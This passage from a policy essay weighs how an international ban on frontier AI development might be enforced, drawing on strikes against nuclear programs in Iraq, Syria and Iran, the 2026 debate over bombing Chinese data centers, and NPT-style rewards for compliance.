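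Several historians think the strike nevertheless made the danger worse. Osirak was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and French staff and international inspectors would have been watching it. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that before 1981 Iraq had only a hesitant, disorganized interest in a bomb. A few months after the strike, Saddam Hussein released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention to lead a secret enrichment program. The program grew to involve thousands of scientists, and inspectors missed it for a decade.

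There is strong evidence that the 1981 strike on the Osirak reactor changed Iraq's methods. The program moved from a reactor that foreigners could watch to technology they had stopped looking for. The evidence that the strike created Iraq's desire for a bomb is weaker. Iraqi leaders had shown interest in the 1970s, Iraq was already at war with Iran, and the secret program made slow progress until the late 1980s. Nobody can know what Iraq would have done with Osirak. But the 1991 war stopped the secret program, and without that war the strike might now look like a serious mistake.

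Israel had a better result in Syria. On 6 September 2007, it destroyed a reactor that North Korea had helped Syria build in the desert. Syria denied that it was a reactor, cleared the site and did not retaliate. Israel said nothing publicly for more than ten years, which let the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, avoid admitting what he had lost. There is no sign that Syria rebuilt the reactor. Syria had depended on foreign help for the project, and civil war broke out in 2011.

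The attacks on Iran in June 2025 were much larger. Israel bombed nuclear sites and killed nuclear scientists, and the United States then dropped its heaviest conventional bombs on an enrichment plant inside a mountain. The Pentagon estimated that the attacks had set Iran's nuclear program back by up to two years, while an early, leaked American intelligence assessment suggested a delay of only months. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar before a ceasefire ended the fighting after 12 days.

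Before the attacks, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. The attacks damaged the program, but inspectors then lost track of the uranium, so other governments knew less about what remained.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to preempt Iran's nuclear program. The comparison is apt but not entirely encouraging. Syria lost a single imported reactor that it couldn't replace, while Iraq and Iran had their own scientists and other ways to continue. A country that violated an AI ban would probably have experienced researchers, scattered chips and copies of its algorithms, so its program would recover more like Iran's than Syria's.

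### When the violator has nuclear weapons

Unlike these three countries, the United States, China and Russia could retaliate with nuclear weapons, and governments have been much more cautious about attacking such states. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1963 and 1964, but President Johnson decided against it even though China did not yet have a bomb. In 1969, Soviet diplomats asked how Washington would react to a strike on China, by then nuclear-armed, but the Soviet Union never carried one out.

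Nuclear weapons don't protect a country from every attack. In May 2025, India and Pakistan bombed each other's air bases and stopped after four days. In June 2025, Ukraine destroyed Russian bombers capable of carrying nuclear weapons, and Russia responded with conventional weapons. These cases suggest that a limited strike on a nuclear state would probably not lead straight to nuclear war. But there are few examples, and none of these attacks threatened to deprive a government of something it considered essential to its future power.

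An attack on frontier AI would also be hard to keep small. It could require striking dozens of data centers, many of which would also serve banks, hospitals and the armed forces. China would have more targets to hit in the United States than the United States would have in China, and fewer ways to reach them with conventional weapons.

The early, quiet approach carries over best from the precedents. A government could sabotage a few sites without claiming responsibility, as Israel did in Syria, and give the violator a chance to stop without public humiliation. It could also block the supply of chips. These steps wouldn't end a determined great power's project, but they could allow time for negotiation at a much lower risk of war.

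### The 2026 debate over striking data centers

In early September 2026, news outlets ran headlines saying that a former Obama administration official wanted the United States to consider bombing Chinese data centers. Their source was *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report that Jacob Stokes, an Asia specialist at the think tank CNAS, had published on 27 August.

The report's recommendations are milder than the headlines. Stokes asks the government to run an exercise to test when and how the United States might stop China from developing AGI. Stokes also recommends preparing to copy or steal the technology if China develops it first, and opening diplomatic channels on AI with China and American allies.

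The report does discuss force. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes as writing that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions" and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation." According to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, Stokes calls strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. At an online event, he urged the Pentagon and the National Security Agency to start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action.

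The arms analyst William Hartung replied that an attack would risk war between two nuclear powers. *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), an article on the Chinese-language news site 华侨网, reports that he considered it extremely reckless to bomb data centers over how China might or might not use them in the future. The article itself calls American threats of this kind a serious violation of international norms.

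Stokes's own analysis also weakens the case for a strike. CNAS argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a country would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and might fail. If so, waiting is less dangerous than MAIM's supporters think, which makes a preventive war harder to justify.

The debate concerned a country that had broken no promise. Under a ban, China would have agreed to limits and to consequences for exceeding them, and the United States would face the same threat. An attack could still lead to war, but other governments would find it easier to support, and China could avoid it by keeping the agreement. But public talk of strikes before any agreement gives both countries a reason to hide and protect their data centers, which would make a later ban harder to verify.

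### Rewards for compliance

To deter a government, others must threaten to punish violations and also convince it that it will be better off if it complies. Rewards for compliance add to the penalty because a violator can lose them. In the earlier example with no risk of catastrophe, inspectors had to catch 90 percent of violations when the prize was worth nine times the penalty. If a violator also lost benefits worth twice the original penalty, catching 75 percent would be enough.

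The best-known bargain of this kind is in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, the treaty recognized their right to civilian nuclear energy, and the other members promised to help them develop it. About 190 states have joined, and dozens that could probably have built a bomb have not done so. The offer of civilian nuclear power explains only part of this restraint, because many of these states also had American protection or faced no serious threat.

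Civilian help can also bring a country closer to a bomb. India, which never joined the treaty, made the plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974 in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries that received civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programs, especially if they felt threatened.

Scher and colleagues suggest offering countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Handing over chips would repeat the nuclear treaty's problem, since a government could later use them for a forbidden training run. With AI, a safer option is to let members use existing models over the internet, with the models running on monitored chips in other countries. A hospital in Kenya could use the same medical model as one in Boston without Kenya owning a large data center, and the supplier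 could cut off the service within minutes if Kenya's government broke the ban.

Governments would worry that suppliers might also cut them off in an unrelated quarrel. The International Atomic Energy Agency has partly addressed this problem for nuclear power. Since 2019, it has kept a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries that lose their normal supply for political reasons. An AI ban could similarly set aside data centers in several countries and end a member's access only if it were found to have violated the ban.

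The United States and China already have AI, so access to it would not tempt them. Each would most want assurance that the other was not about to overtake or attack it, but governments have often broken security promises. Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory in 1994 in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, and Russia invaded it twenty years later. Libya abandoned its weapons program in 2003, and NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, in 2011.

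A government that remembers these cases may conclude that compliance makes it vulnerable. Promises of safety are especially hard to combine with a threat to bomb data centers, because a state that has exposed its computers depends on its rival's restraint. The two sides could reduce this fear by listing in advance the few violations that would justify an attack, such as seizing declared chips for a large training run, and by having inspectors from other countries help confirm them. Confirmation would have to be quick, because such a run could be over in weeks.
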